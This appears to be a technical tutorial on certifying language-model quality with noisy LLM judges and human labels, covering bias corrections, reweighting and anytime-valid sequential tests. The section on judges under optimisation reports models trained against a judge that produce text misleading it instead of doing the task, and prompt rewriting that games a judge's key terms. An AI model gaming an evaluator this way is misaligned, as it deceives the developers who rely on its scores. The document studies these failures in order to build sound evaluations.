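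*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that in large samples, even the unweighted prediction-powered estimate has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. The paper also tests both methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other chatbots. It uses 414 to 494 votes per pair and treats 10% of them as labelled. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with weighted prediction-powered inference and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, on a scale from 0 to 1.

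Rogan–Gladen is appealing because its labels can come from another model. The weighted formula uses the difference between the judge's average score on unlabelled responses and its average on labelled ones. If the labelled responses come from a model with a different acceptance rate, this difference averages $D$ times the true difference between the models' acceptance rates, rather than zero. Dividing by $D$ recovers the true difference. One labelled set could then be used for any number of models, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same for all of them.

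The saving would be large. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the same relation into a release test. With the error rates from the 400 labels, the judge should accept 78% of responses from a model whose true rate is 70%. Allowing for sampling error raises the pass mark to about 80.8%, so the running example passes with 82%. But a model with a true rate of 75% would pass only about 55% of the time, compared with about 70% using human labels alone. If the developer knew the error rates exactly, the pass mark would fall to 78.7% and the same model would almost always pass. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap, and 5,000 old labels seem to offer a way to close it.

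### What happens when the error rates come from the reference model

Suppose people accept 70% of the reference model's responses, and that the judge's sensitivity on them is also 0.96 but its specificity is 0.80. With these rates, the corrected acceptance rate for the fine-tuned model becomes

$$\frac{0.82+0.80-1}{0.96+0.80-1}=\frac{0.62}{0.76}\approx0.816,$$

which is 4.9 points higher than with the model's own error rates. Fiedler derives the general error. If $q_0'$, $q_1'$ and $D'$ belong to the model that supplied the labels, the bias in large samples is

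$$\frac{G\,(q_1-q_1')+(1-G)\,(q_0'-q_0)}{D'} .$$

If the judge is more lenient toward the new model's responses, whether good or bad, both terms are positive and the estimate is too high. In this example, if the developer treated the old error rates as exact, they would certify a model with a true acceptance rate of 63% as above 70% about half the time.

Prediction-powered inference also fails if the developer takes the correction term from the reference model instead of measuring it on the fine-tuned model. The reference model's correction is −3.2 points, which would give an estimate of 0.788 instead of 0.760.

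The judge's specificity can fall even if training has improved the model. Of every 100 responses from the reference model, 30 are bad, and the judge catches 24 of these and misses 6. Of every 100 from the fine-tuned model, 25 are bad, and the judge catches 16 and misses 9. Training has removed a third of the failures that the judge can catch but increased the ones it misses by half, so specificity has fallen from 80% to 64%.

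To see when this happens, let $w$ be the ratio of a response's probability under the fine-tuned model to its probability under the reference model, and let $a$ be 1 if the judge accepts the response and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the reference model's bad responses gives

$$1-q_0=(1-q_0')+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\rm bad}(w,a)}{\mathbb{E}_{\rm bad}[w]} .$$

Training against a proxy reward tends to increase $w$ for responses that the proxy scores highly. The covariance is therefore positive if the judge tends to overrate the same bad responses as the proxy. Medical tests rarely have this problem because patients aren't selected for their ability to pass them.

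### What the methods assume about transfer

Fiedler reports that Lee and colleagues showed the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid for a new set of responses if the judge's verdict depends only on whether a response is truly good. This condition is much stronger than accuracy. It fails, for example, if the judge is more likely to accept a bad answer when it sounds confident and one model sounds more confident than the other.

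The other methods avoid this assumption by not transferring anything. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* draws the labelled responses at random from the same set as the unlabelled ones and leaves shifts between sets to future work. Feng and colleagues estimate the error rates on the model under test. They describe their guarantee as holding for finite samples, but their theorem limits the rate of false certificates to the chosen level plus a remainder of unspecified size, which shrinks as the samples grow. Their guarantee is therefore approximate, like the earlier normal bounds.

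In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the model's quality and the judge's error rates together, but keep each error rate within an interval. By default they use 75% intervals built from the labels, which in the running example would keep the specificity between about 0.58 and 0.69. They also assume that both sets of responses come from the same model. Their method reduced the mean squared error by up to 9% relative to other methods that pool all responses. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to 30% relative to the best alternative.

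To get lower variance, Shen and colleagues accept a biased estimate whenever an interval misses the true error rate. That may be reasonable for estimation, but a certificate has to limit how often it overstates quality. Their framework also allows intervals from outside sources, which would bring back the transfer problem. For example, a narrow interval around the judge's specificity of 0.80 on the reference model would exclude its true specificity on the fine-tuned model and push the estimate up.

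### Judge errors change from model to model

Judges make different errors on different models even when nobody has trained either model against them. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. A judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the right choice. On biology, the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but when Fiedler applied the judge's error rates on Qwen to both models, Gemma came out 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

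With labels for each model, prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the lead, 14.9 points, was too high. Even the lower end of the interval, 5.9 points, was above the true lead.

Mathematics is the more worrying case because the judge's error rates looked similar for the two models. Youden's index was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero. The models were practically tied, but using the same error rates for both put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded a tie. Finding no significant change in the judge's errors therefore does not justify reusing old error rates.

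Newer models can also be harder to judge. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair of answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems. They trained the judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the newer answers in all nine combinations of three base models and three training methods. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

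These errors can make a model look better or worse. Optimisation against a judge is more dangerous because it pushes them in one direction.

### Judges under optimisation

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to judges during training. A model took the place of humans, as in the 2022 experiments of Gao and colleagues. This "gold" judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave a score directly. Others, called reasoning judges, first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge.

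On a fixed set of responses, the two kinds of judge agreed with the gold judge almost equally well. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a direct judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 and a reasoning judge with 8 billion scored 89.3. The researchers then trained three small language models against the judges for up to 1,200 steps and tested them on 1,000 new prompts.

Most of the models trained against direct judges eventually received the maximum score from those judges, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and a penalty on policy divergence did not prevent it either. Giving a direct judge detailed scoring criteria for each prompt raised its agreement to 89.7, but the model trained against it still deteriorated. High agreement before training was therefore a poor guide to the judge's errors afterwards.

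With the reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores also rose, slowly at first and then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read the outputs of one trained model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it was no longer doing the tasks. In all of the more than 100 examples they inspected, it produced text that misled the judge into giving a high score.

The same model scored 89.6% on creative writing in Arena-Hard, above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark with different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares two responses instead of scoring one. Another model, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The other two base models did not transfer this well. Still, the developer in the running example could choose a judge from another company,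 never use it in training, and get a badly inflated score.

A few human labels would have exposed the problem. If people rejected all of the first 20 responses, the exact 95% upper bound on the acceptance rate would be 14%. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's prompt specifically to catch these outputs, but the judge still missed them.

A judge can stop being useful even when the evaluated model's weights don't change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that automatically rewrite a model's instructions to raise its score, mostly on contract review. One judge checked whether the model's explanations matched those of human reviewers, and it favoured certain key terms. The system rewrote the instructions so that every explanation contained those terms. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no more precise at finding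 defects. These figures are rough because the test suites had only 9 to 100 cases and the pass rates came from single runs.

Wahi also found that fitting a judge to a few labels made it look better than it was. A judge of code quality reached 80% agreement with the reference scores on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but 51.9% on all 54, which implies about 41% on the other 39. Part of that gap may come from the reference scores, because experts scored the first 15 directories and a model scored the rest.

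In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) separate two requirements for a sound test of a system that improves itself. The test tasks must not have been used to select changes, and the grader must not share the systematic errors of the judge that guided development. They examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, and 60% of these reported a test on unused tasks. New prompts meet only the first requirement. In a self-play study they cite, the model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's outputs while accuracy against a hidden answer key stayed the same. Human labels usually meet the second requirement, although training can also produce responses that mislead human raters.

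### Reweighting the reference model's labels

The developer could also reuse the 5,000 old labels without a judge. A careful rater who does not know which model wrote a response should give it the same label either way. The labels for the reference model's responses can therefore stand in for new ones if the developer reweights them to match how often the fine-tuned model would give each response:

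$$\hat G_{\rm IW}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,r(x_i,y_i),\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_i\mid x_i)} .$$

This is importance weighting, which we used earlier to adjust October's labels to March's mix of prompts. The developer can compute both probabilities by running the two models. The reference model's probability cancels when we take the average, so the estimate is unbiased as long as the reference model could have produced every response that the fine-tuned model gives.

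The difficulty is the size of the weights. In large samples, the effective sample size is about $n/\mathbb{E}_{\rm ref}[w^2]$. One factor of $w$ turns an average over the reference model's responses into an average over the fine-tuned model's, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rm ref}[w^2]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w]\ \ge\ e^{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log w]}=e^{K},$$

where $K$ is the policy divergence. The inequality is Jensen's, which says that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. To match $m$ fresh labels, the developer therefore needs at least $m\,e^K$ old ones.

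| Policy divergence (nats) | Old labels per fresh label, at least | To match 400 fresh labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.2 | 480 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1,090 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 2,960 |
| 5 | 148 | 59,400 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 8.8 million |

At a divergence of 10 nats, the 5,000 old labels together carry less information than one fresh label. This is not unusual, because divergence adds up over a response. An average of 0.02 nats per token (a word or piece of a word) gives 10 nats after 500 tokens.

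The true requirement can be higher than the table suggests. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) explains that the accuracy of reweighting depends on the chi-squared divergence, which here equals $\mathbb{E}_{\rm ref}[w^2]-1$. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the average squared weight can exceed $e^K$ by any amount. But a few enormous weights can dominate this average and make the task look harder than it is. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that when $\log w$ stays close to its average, somewhat more than $e^K$ samples are enough and far fewer are not.

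A typical response from the fine-tuned model is about $e^K$ times as likely under that model as under the reference model, so the reference model produces such responses only about once in $e^K$ draws. As a check, best-of-$n$ sampling with $n = 60{,}000$ has a policy divergence of about 10 nats and an average squared weight of $n^2/(2n-1)$, or about 30,000, which is close to the 22,000 in the table.

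With too few labels, reweighting can also produce a false certificate. Many analysts divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ to stabilise the estimate. Suppose the fine-tuned model mostly gives a new kind of response that people reject, and none of the 5,000 old responses is of that kind. The normalised estimate then reflects only the kinds of response in the sample and could be close to 100%. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that such failures are likely in the worst case when the sample is much smaller than $e^K$. They also warn against using the sample variance to judge accuracy, because the responses with the largest weights never appeared in the sample. An average weight far below its expected value of 1 is one warning sign.

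Reweighting can still save labels for a very small update. If the model keeps the higher-scoring of two responses, no weight exceeds 2, and 400 old labels are worth about 300 fresh ones.

### A procedure for the developer

Before certifying a model, the developer should freeze it and collect fresh human labels on its responses. Older labels can help plan the sample or choose a judge, but they should not count toward the certificate unless the policy divergence is close to zero. The number of fresh labels needed can be modest. In the running example, 400 are enough to meet the threshold without a judge.

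If the developer uses a judge, it should play no part in training, whether as the reward model or to select checkpoints (versions of the model saved along the way). It is also sensible to avoid a judge that shares the reward model's base model or preference data, since the two are then more likely to make the same mistakes. Choosing among several judges, like tuning one, needs its own set of labels, as Feng and colleagues note. These precautions make the judge more useful, but the results of Liu and colleagues are a reason to measure its errors on the final model anyway.

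The developer should also label some responses at several checkpoints to track how the correction term changes during training. Between the reference model and the fine-tuned model, the judge's acceptance rate rises from about 73% to 81%, while the human rate rises from 70% to 75%. The correction term moves from −3.2 to −6.0 points, so 2.8 points of the apparent gain exist only in the judge's scores.

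Sensitivity and specificity also need monitoring, because they can change while the correction term barely moves. If people had accepted only 60% of the reference model's responses, its correction term would have been −5.6 points, almost the same as the fine-tuned model's, even though the judge's specificity still fell from 0.80 to 0.64.

With 100 labels per checkpoint, this check can detect only large changes. The difference between two correction terms has a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is larger than the 2.8-point change in the example. The fall in specificity would be about 1.3 standard errors, or about 2.7 with 400 labels per checkpoint. The check can reveal a collapse like the one in Liu and colleagues' experiment early enough to stop training, but a stable result is too imprecise to replace new labels on the final model.

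## Labelling one response at a time and stopping early

Four hundred labels may be far too many or far too few. If people would accept 85% of the model's responses, a suitable test can show that the rate exceeds 70% after about 50 labels. If they would accept only 72%, even 3,000 labels might not be enough. The developer does not know the true rate, and so may want to label one response at a time and stop once the result is clear. The fixed-sample bounds assume that the developer chose the number of labels in advance, so they fail if the developer stops when the results look favourable.

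### What repeated checks do to the error rate

Suppose the developer checks the result after 80, 160, 240, 320 and 400 labels and stops at the first check that passes at the 5% level. Each check gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck. The false alarm rate grows more slowly than the number of checks because each sample contains the earlier ones. For a two-sided test, it rises from 5% to about 14% with five equally spaced checks and 19% with ten. For the one-sided test that a certificate uses, it rises to about 13% and 17%.

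A developer who kept labelling and checking forever would eventually certify a model whose true rate is exactly 70%, because the sample average sooner or later differs from the true rate by any given number of standard errors. Extending a study after a near miss is a milder case of the same mistake. If raters had accepted 290 of 400 responses and the developer bought 200 more labels and tested again, the developer would have checked twice despite planning to check only once.

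One fix is to divide the error level among the checks, for example 1% for each of five. This is valid but stricter than necessary. In the running example, a model with a true rate of 70% would get 300 or more acceptances 1.6% of the time. This is above the 1% limit, so the model being tested would fail at the last check. The developer also has to choose the number of checks in advance.

### From Wald's test to betting

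The statistician Abraham Wald found a better method during the Second World War, when inspectors wanted to test military supplies without using up more than necessary. Wald's sequential test compares two specific hypotheses, such as acceptance rates of 70% and 76%. After each label, the analyst divides the probability of all the labels so far under the second hypothesis by their probability under the first. Each acceptance multiplies this ratio by $0.76/0.70\approx1.086$, and each rejection multiplies it by $0.24/0.30=0.8$. The analyst stops in favour of 76% if the ratio is large enough, stops in favour of 70% if it is small enough, and otherwise takes another label.

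Wald's ratio requires the exact probability of each label under each hypothesis. These probabilities are easy to calculate for accept/reject labels but not for scores on a scale, whose distribution is unknown. The betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which we used earlier for a fixed sample, doesn't need them. They describe it as a generalisation of Wald's test.

To test whether the acceptance rate is 70% or less, the gambler again starts with a wealth of 1 and places a bet $\lambda_i$ between 0 and $1/0.7$ before each label $X_i$, which multiplies the wealth by

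$$1+\lambda_i\,(X_i-0.7).$$

If the true rate is $G$, the expected value of this factor is $1+\lambda_i(G-0.7)$, which is at most 1 when $G\le0.7$. So if the hypothesis is true, the gambler cannot expect to gain on any label, whatever has happened so far. Mathematicians call a process with this property a supermartingale. The limit on the bet keeps the wealth from becoming negative.

The developer certifies the model as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\delta$, or 20 at the 5% level. Ville's inequality (1939) says that if the hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. Suppose a gambler stops betting once the wealth reaches 20. Betting zero from then on is a permitted strategy, so the expected final wealth under the hypothesis is still at most 1. The gambler ends with at least 20 whenever the wealth reaches 20 along the way. By Markov's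 inequality, the probability of this is at most 1/20, however many labels the developer collects.

A test with this property is anytime-valid. The developer can check after every label, stop for any reason, or collect more labels after an inconclusive result. Giving up early is safe because it never produces a certificate, but restarting the test with a wealth of 1 is not, since it gives the model another chance to pass by luck.

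The guarantee still depends on the order of the labels. If raters return the easy responses first and these are mostly good, the early labels have a higher expected value than $G$ and the bets become favourable. The developer should therefore process labels in the order in which the responses were drawn, even if this means waiting for late labels.

### How large to bet

For a guess $g$ at the true rate, the best constant bet is $(g-0.7)/(0.7\times0.3)$. With $g=0.76$ this is 0.286, and the wealth then equals Wald's ratio exactly. If the guess is right, the average growth of the logarithm of the wealth per label is

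$$0.76\log(1.086)+0.24\log(0.8)\approx0.0089 .$$

The wealth has to grow by a factor of 20, so the test takes about $\log(20)/0.0089\approx335$ labels on average. Roughly half of tests finish within 260 labels, and more than a quarter need over 400. If the true rate is 85%, the best bet is 0.714, and about 49 labels are enough.

A bet can be too large. If the developer bets 0.714 and the true rate is only 76%, each rejection halves the wealth and there are too few acceptances to make up for it. The wealth then tends toward zero even though the model should pass.

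A developer who does not know the true rate can divide the starting wealth between several bets. The total is still a supermartingale, so the guarantee holds. If half is placed on each of the two bets above, the more successful half has to grow by a factor of up to 40 instead of 20, which takes only a few more labels if growth is fast.

| Bet | Labels needed at a true rate of 76% | At 85% |
|---|---|---|
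| 0.286 | 335 | 82 |
| 0.714 | usually never passes | 49 |
| Half of the wealth on each | 410 | 57 |

### Confidence sequences and their width

So far the gambler has bet only against 70%. If the gambler bets against every possible rate $m$, as with a fixed sample, the lowest $m$ at which the wealth has not yet reached $1/\delta$ after $t$ labels is a lower bound $L_t$, and

$$\Pr\big(L_t\le G\ \text{for every } t\big)\ge1-\delta .$$

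Such a series of bounds is called a confidence sequence. All the bounds hold simultaneously, so the developer can report the current one at any time and never has to lower it. A fixed-sample bound guarantees $L_n\le G$ only at one chosen $n$.

Being able to stop early makes the margin wider. Suppose that, against each $m$, the gambler spreads the starting wealth evenly over guesses at every rate above $m$. After 300 acceptances in 400 labels, the lower bound is about 0.680, compared with 0.712 for the exact binomial bound on a fixed sample. The margin below the observed 75% is therefore 7 points instead of 3.8. If the observed rate stayed at 75%, the bound would pass 0.70 after about 820 labels. At 400 labels, the constant bet of 0.286 gives a higher bound, 0.694, but it would do worse at very different sample sizes.

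In principle, the extra width, relative to an interval that allows no early stopping, grows extremely slowly with the number of labels $t$. The margin of the best confidence sequences shrinks like $\sqrt{\log\log t/t}$ instead of $1/\sqrt t$, and Waudby-Smith and Ramdas point out that $\log\log t$ is only about 5.2 when $t$ is $10^{80}$, the number of atoms in the universe. The difference is still large at realistic sample sizes. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated study with 10,000 items and about 2,000 human labels. The two-sided 95% interval was about 0.054 wide when it had to hold at every moment and 0.034 when it had to hold only at the end. Since width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels, allowing a stop at any time widened the interval as much as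 discarding about 60% of the labels would.

### Betting with a judge

A judge can speed up the test if the gambler bets on the prediction-powered value of each label instead of the label itself. Take the pool of 10,400 responses that the judge has scored, of which it accepts 82%. The developer draws a response at random from the pool, has a person label it, and calculates

$$Z_i=\bar J+X_i-J_i ,$$

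where $\bar J=0.82$ is the judge's average over the pool. This is the prediction-powered estimate from a single label. Its expected value is the pool's true acceptance rate, however bad the judge is, so the gambler can bet on $Z_i$ in place of $X_i$ and Ville's inequality still applies.

$Z_i$ is 0.82 when the judge and the person agree, −0.18 when the judge wrongly accepts, and 1.82 when it wrongly rejects. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 9% of the pool and wrongly rejects 3%, as it did among the 400 labelled responses. The pool's true acceptance rate is then 76%, and the best constant bet against 70% is about 0.41. With this bet, agreement multiplies the wealth by 1.05, a wrongful acceptance by 0.64 and a wrongful rejection by 1.46. The test takes about 225 labels on average, a third fewer than without the judge.

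As with a fixed sample, this certificate covers only the responses in the pool unless the developer also accounts for sampling error in the judge's average.

### Choosing which responses to label

Random sampling uses many labels on responses where the judge is almost certainly right. Labelling mainly where the judge is unsure seems more efficient, but *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the plain average of such labels can be biased.

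The remedy is the inverse weighting that we used earlier for oversampled medical prompts. Let $r_i$ be the probability of drawing response $i$ relative to a uniform draw, so that $r_i=2$ means twice as likely. The developer divides each correction by this number:

$$Z_i=\bar J+\frac{X_i-J_i}{r_i}.$$

The expected value of $Z_i$ is again the pool's true acceptance rate, as long as every response whose label could differ from the judge's score has a positive chance of selection.

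The classic rule for choosing the probabilities is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman proposed for surveys in 1934. It draws each item with probability proportional to the standard deviation of its unknown value, which minimises the variance of the estimate for a fixed number of draws. If a judge gives one response a 50% chance of being acceptable and another a 99% chance, the standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.1, so the first is about five times as likely to receive a label.

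With betting, this rule can backfire, because the gambler has to choose the bet before knowing which response comes next, and the wealth must stay nonnegative whatever happens. Suppose some responses that the judge accepts have $r_i=0.1$. If a person rejects one of them, $Z_i$ is $0.82-1/0.1=-9.18$, so the gambler can never bet more than 0.101. With uniform draws, the worst value is −0.18 and the limit is 1.14.

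The small bet slows the test even if no such surprise occurs. If every label agreed with the judge, the largest permitted bets would reach a wealth of 20 after about 24 labels with uniform draws and about 250 with the uneven draws. The variance does not reflect this slowdown, because the possibility of a very unlikely disagreement hardly affects the variance but limits the size of every bet.

### SOLD

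Sequential Decisions with Optimal Labelling Designs (SOLD) takes this limit into account. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) introduced it in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* to help developers tell whether a model update improved accuracy, worsened it or left it about the same.

For each prompt in a pool, the outcome is 1 if only the new version of the model answers correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. The average outcome $\theta$ is the change in accuracy. Given a tolerance $\tau$, the model has improved if $\theta>\tau$, worsened if $\theta<-\tau$, and changed negligibly otherwise. If both versions give the same final answer to a prompt, the outcome is 0 and nobody has to label the answers.

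SOLD runs four betting tests on the same labels:

- The developer declares the update improved after ruling out $\theta\le\tau$.
- The developer declares it worsened after ruling out $\theta\ge-\tau$.
- The developer declares it negligible after ruling out both $\theta\ge\tau$ and $\theta\le-\tau$.

Each test must reach a wealth of $2/\delta$, or 40 at the 5% level, to rule out its hypothesis. Twice the usual threshold is enough for four tests because, whatever the truth is, only two of them can lead to a wrong decision. For example, if the update is an improvement, the developer can make a wrong decision only by ruling out $\theta\ge-\tau$ or $\theta\ge\tau$. Each of these errors has a probability of at most 2.5%.

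#### The labelling rule

Before labelling starts, the judge gives each prompt a probability for each of the three outcomes. The average of the outcomes under these probabilities is the judge's prediction. Zhou and colleagues define the downside $h$ of a prompt as the largest amount by which its outcome could fall below the prediction. To test for an improvement, SOLD chooses labelling probabilities that satisfy

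$$r(x)\ge t\,h(x)\quad\text{for every prompt } x,$$

where a larger $t$ permits a larger bet. The probabilities must average 1, so a larger $t$ also leaves less freedom to concentrate on the most informative prompts. SOLD picks the combination under which the logarithm of the wealth should grow fastest. Above the minimum, it distributes the probabilities so that a small increase would speed up growth equally for every prompt.

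Zhou and colleagues compare two prompts to show the difference from Neyman allocation. For the first, the judge gives a 99% chance that only the new version is right and 0.5% to each of the other two outcomes. The standard deviation is 0.157, but the outcome could be −1, almost 2 below the prediction. For the second, the judge gives each version a 40% chance of being the only correct one, so the standard deviation is 0.894 and the outcome could fall at most 1 below the prediction. Neyman allocation labels the first prompt about a sixth as often as the second, although the first could fall about twice as far below its prediction. As a result, the first prompt restricts the bet about eleven times as much.

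This makes Neyman allocation worse as the judge becomes more confident. In one set of simulated prompts, the optimal rule gathered evidence about as fast as Neyman allocation when the judge was 60% accurate and about 220 times as fast when it was 99.9% accurate.

Declaring an update negligible requires two tests that bet in opposite directions, and a labelling rule that suits one may not suit the other. In that case, SOLD can choose at random between two rules at each step. In an example with only two prompts, choosing at random needed about 17% fewer draws than the best single rule.

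The judge's probabilities may be wrong, so SOLD mixes its sampling rule with uniform sampling, which gets 25% of the weight on the first draw and 2.5% on the hundredth. It also spreads the starting wealth over bets from zero up to the calculated one. The developer can refit the judge's probabilities to the labels collected so far. None of this affects the error guarantee, as long as each step uses only earlier labels.

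Zhou and colleagues prove that as $\delta$ approaches zero, no test that bets on these judge-corrected values and almost always reaches the right decision needs fewer draws on average than theirs. The theorem concerns the number of draws, but a developer pays for labels, and a prompt drawn twice needs only one label. The theorem is also a weak guide to what happens at $\delta=0.05$, so the experiments matter more to a developer.

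#### Results in simulation

In the simulations, each pool had 3,000 prompts, the tolerance was 5 points and the true change was 0, 7, 9 or 11 points. When only one version was correct, the judge picked it between 84.1% and 99.9% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues compared SOLD with uniform draws, both with and without the judge's correction, and with Neyman allocation, both alone and mixed equally with uniform draws. They also tested a 2012 rule by Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer for comparing two models, and DISCERN, a 2026 method that does not use the judge to correct its estimate. The table gives the average number of labels relative to SOLD, without refitting, for the simulations and for the MMLU-Pro experiment described below.

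| Method | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SOLD | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform draws with the judge | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer | 1.35 | 3.14 |
| Half Neyman, half uniform | 1.64 | 1.82 |
| Uniform draws without the judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| DISCERN | 2.88 | 6.65 |
| Neyman allocation | 6.49 | 9.47 |

The hardest case was a 7-point improvement when the two versions never gave the same final answer, so every prompt might need a label. As the judge's accuracy rose from 84.1% to 99.9%, the number of labels SOLD needed fell from 1,535 to 518. The number Neyman allocation needed rose from 1,426 at 93.3% accuracy to 2,743 at 99.9%.

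No method made a wrong decision in these runs. In 5,000 other runs where the true change was exactly at the tolerance, where errors are most likely, SOLD made one wrong decision. This rate is far below 5% mainly because SOLD labelled every prompt that needed a label in most of those 5,000 runs, so the answer was known.

Zhou and colleagues also distorted the judge's probabilities in eight ways, for instance by making them overconfident or biased toward one version. SOLD with refitting needed the fewest labels in 189 of 320 combinations and came within 5% of the fewest in 254. Without refitting, SOLD needed up to 2.36 times as many labels in total under the worst distortion. A developer who has not checked the judge's calibration should therefore refit.

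#### Results on EVOUNA and MMLU-Pro

EVOUNA is a collection of questions with answers from five question-answering systems. Human annotators marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Zhou and colleagues treated four pairs of systems as updates, such as GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT, and revealed an annotation only when a method requested it. They tested each pair on two sets of questions, 4,957 in total, with tolerances of 5 and 10 points, which gave 16 cases. The judge combined two language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, and agreed with the annotators on 95.1% of the answers.

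SOLD, with or without refitting, needed the fewest labels in 12 of the 16 cases. On average, the other methods that used the judge's correction needed 1.28 to 2.75 times as many labels, and uniform draws without the judge needed 2.39 times as many. The savings were smaller in the four cases where the update was a real improvement. Those gains exceeded the tolerance by only 0.8 to 2.4 points, so even labelling every question on which the versions differed took 1.94 times as many labels as SOLD.

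The second experiment used MMLU-Pro and four updates of open models, including from Llama-2 7B to Llama-2 13B and from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1. The answer key replaced human labels. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, saw neither the key nor the models' answers and gave each option a probability of being correct. When only one version of a model was right, the judge favoured that version 97.5% to 98.6% of the time.

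Its probabilities were too cautious. Of the answers it assigned a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, 94.3% were correct. Refitting corrected this and reduced the number of labels SOLD needed by a further 14%. SOLD with refitting needed the fewest labels in all eight cases. No method made a wrong decision in any run on either collection.

MMLU-Pro is a favourable case because the judge was far stronger than the models it compared. A developer testing a frontier model may have no such judge. Using the judge's correction with uniform draws gave most of the benefit, and SOLD's labelling rule saved about another 14% of the labels in the simulations and 26% on MMLU-Pro. A developer with a few hundred labels to buy could reasonably choose uniform draws with the judge's correction, which is the simpler method.

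### Other ways to combine a judge with early stopping

Uniform draws also did well in a study of a single model's accuracy. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) builds confidence sequences for a fixed set of questions, using earlier models' results to predict which ones the new model will get right. Its limit on the bet depends on the smallest labelling probability of any question, so giving even one question a low probability lowers the limit on every bet. In simulations with 500 questions, choosing questions for the fastest expected growth did much worse than uniform draws with the same betting method, even when the true probabilities were known.

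Hsu and Shekhar also tried a likelihood ratio, which compares the predicted probabilities with the closest probabilities that give the average being tested. This usually needed fewer labels than betting when the predictions were exact, but it was more sensitive to wrong predictions. No rule for choosing questions was best in all their simulations, and they call their paper preliminary.

AAELI, a method from Gao, Hu and colleagues, uses Neyman allocation to decide whether to request a label as each item arrives. It learns from earlier labels which human verdicts are hardest to predict, and requests more labels for items of that kind. It also learns how best to combine several judges' scores, using empirical likelihood, a technique that reweights the data to satisfy known constraints. The researchers used Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbots, to estimate how often a DeepSeek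 model agreed with people. AAELI needed about 870 labels for an interval 0.10 wide, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative. On news articles labelled by political leaning, it needed 483 instead of 566.

This does not contradict the results for SOLD. AAELI never lets the labelling probability fall below a fixed minimum, which limits the damage from an unexpected label. Zhou and colleagues also prove that if the judge is not nearly certain about any prompt that might need a label, their optimal rule approaches Neyman allocation as the bets become small. In a simulation by Gao, Hu and colleagues, the learned rule had a modest benefit, needing 10.4% fewer labels than uniform selection. Selecting by the judges' uncertainty was no better than uniform selection, and selecting by disagreement among the judges was much worse.

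Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, offer a more general construction. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, like the gambler's wealth. They show how to add predictions to any test that multiplies such factors together, as long as the factors have known limits. If $e(X)$ is the factor for a human label, the developer requests a label with probability $\pi$ and otherwise multiplies by $e(J)$, the factor for the judge's score. When there is a label, the factor is

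$$\frac{e(X)-(1-\pi)\,e(J)}{\pi},$$

which makes the expected factor equal to that of the original test. To keep it from becoming negative, $\pi$ must be at least $1-a/b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the smallest and largest possible values of $e$. With the bet of 0.286 against 70%, these are 0.8 and 1.086, so people must label at least 26% of the responses. Labelling only 1% would limit the bet to about 0.01.

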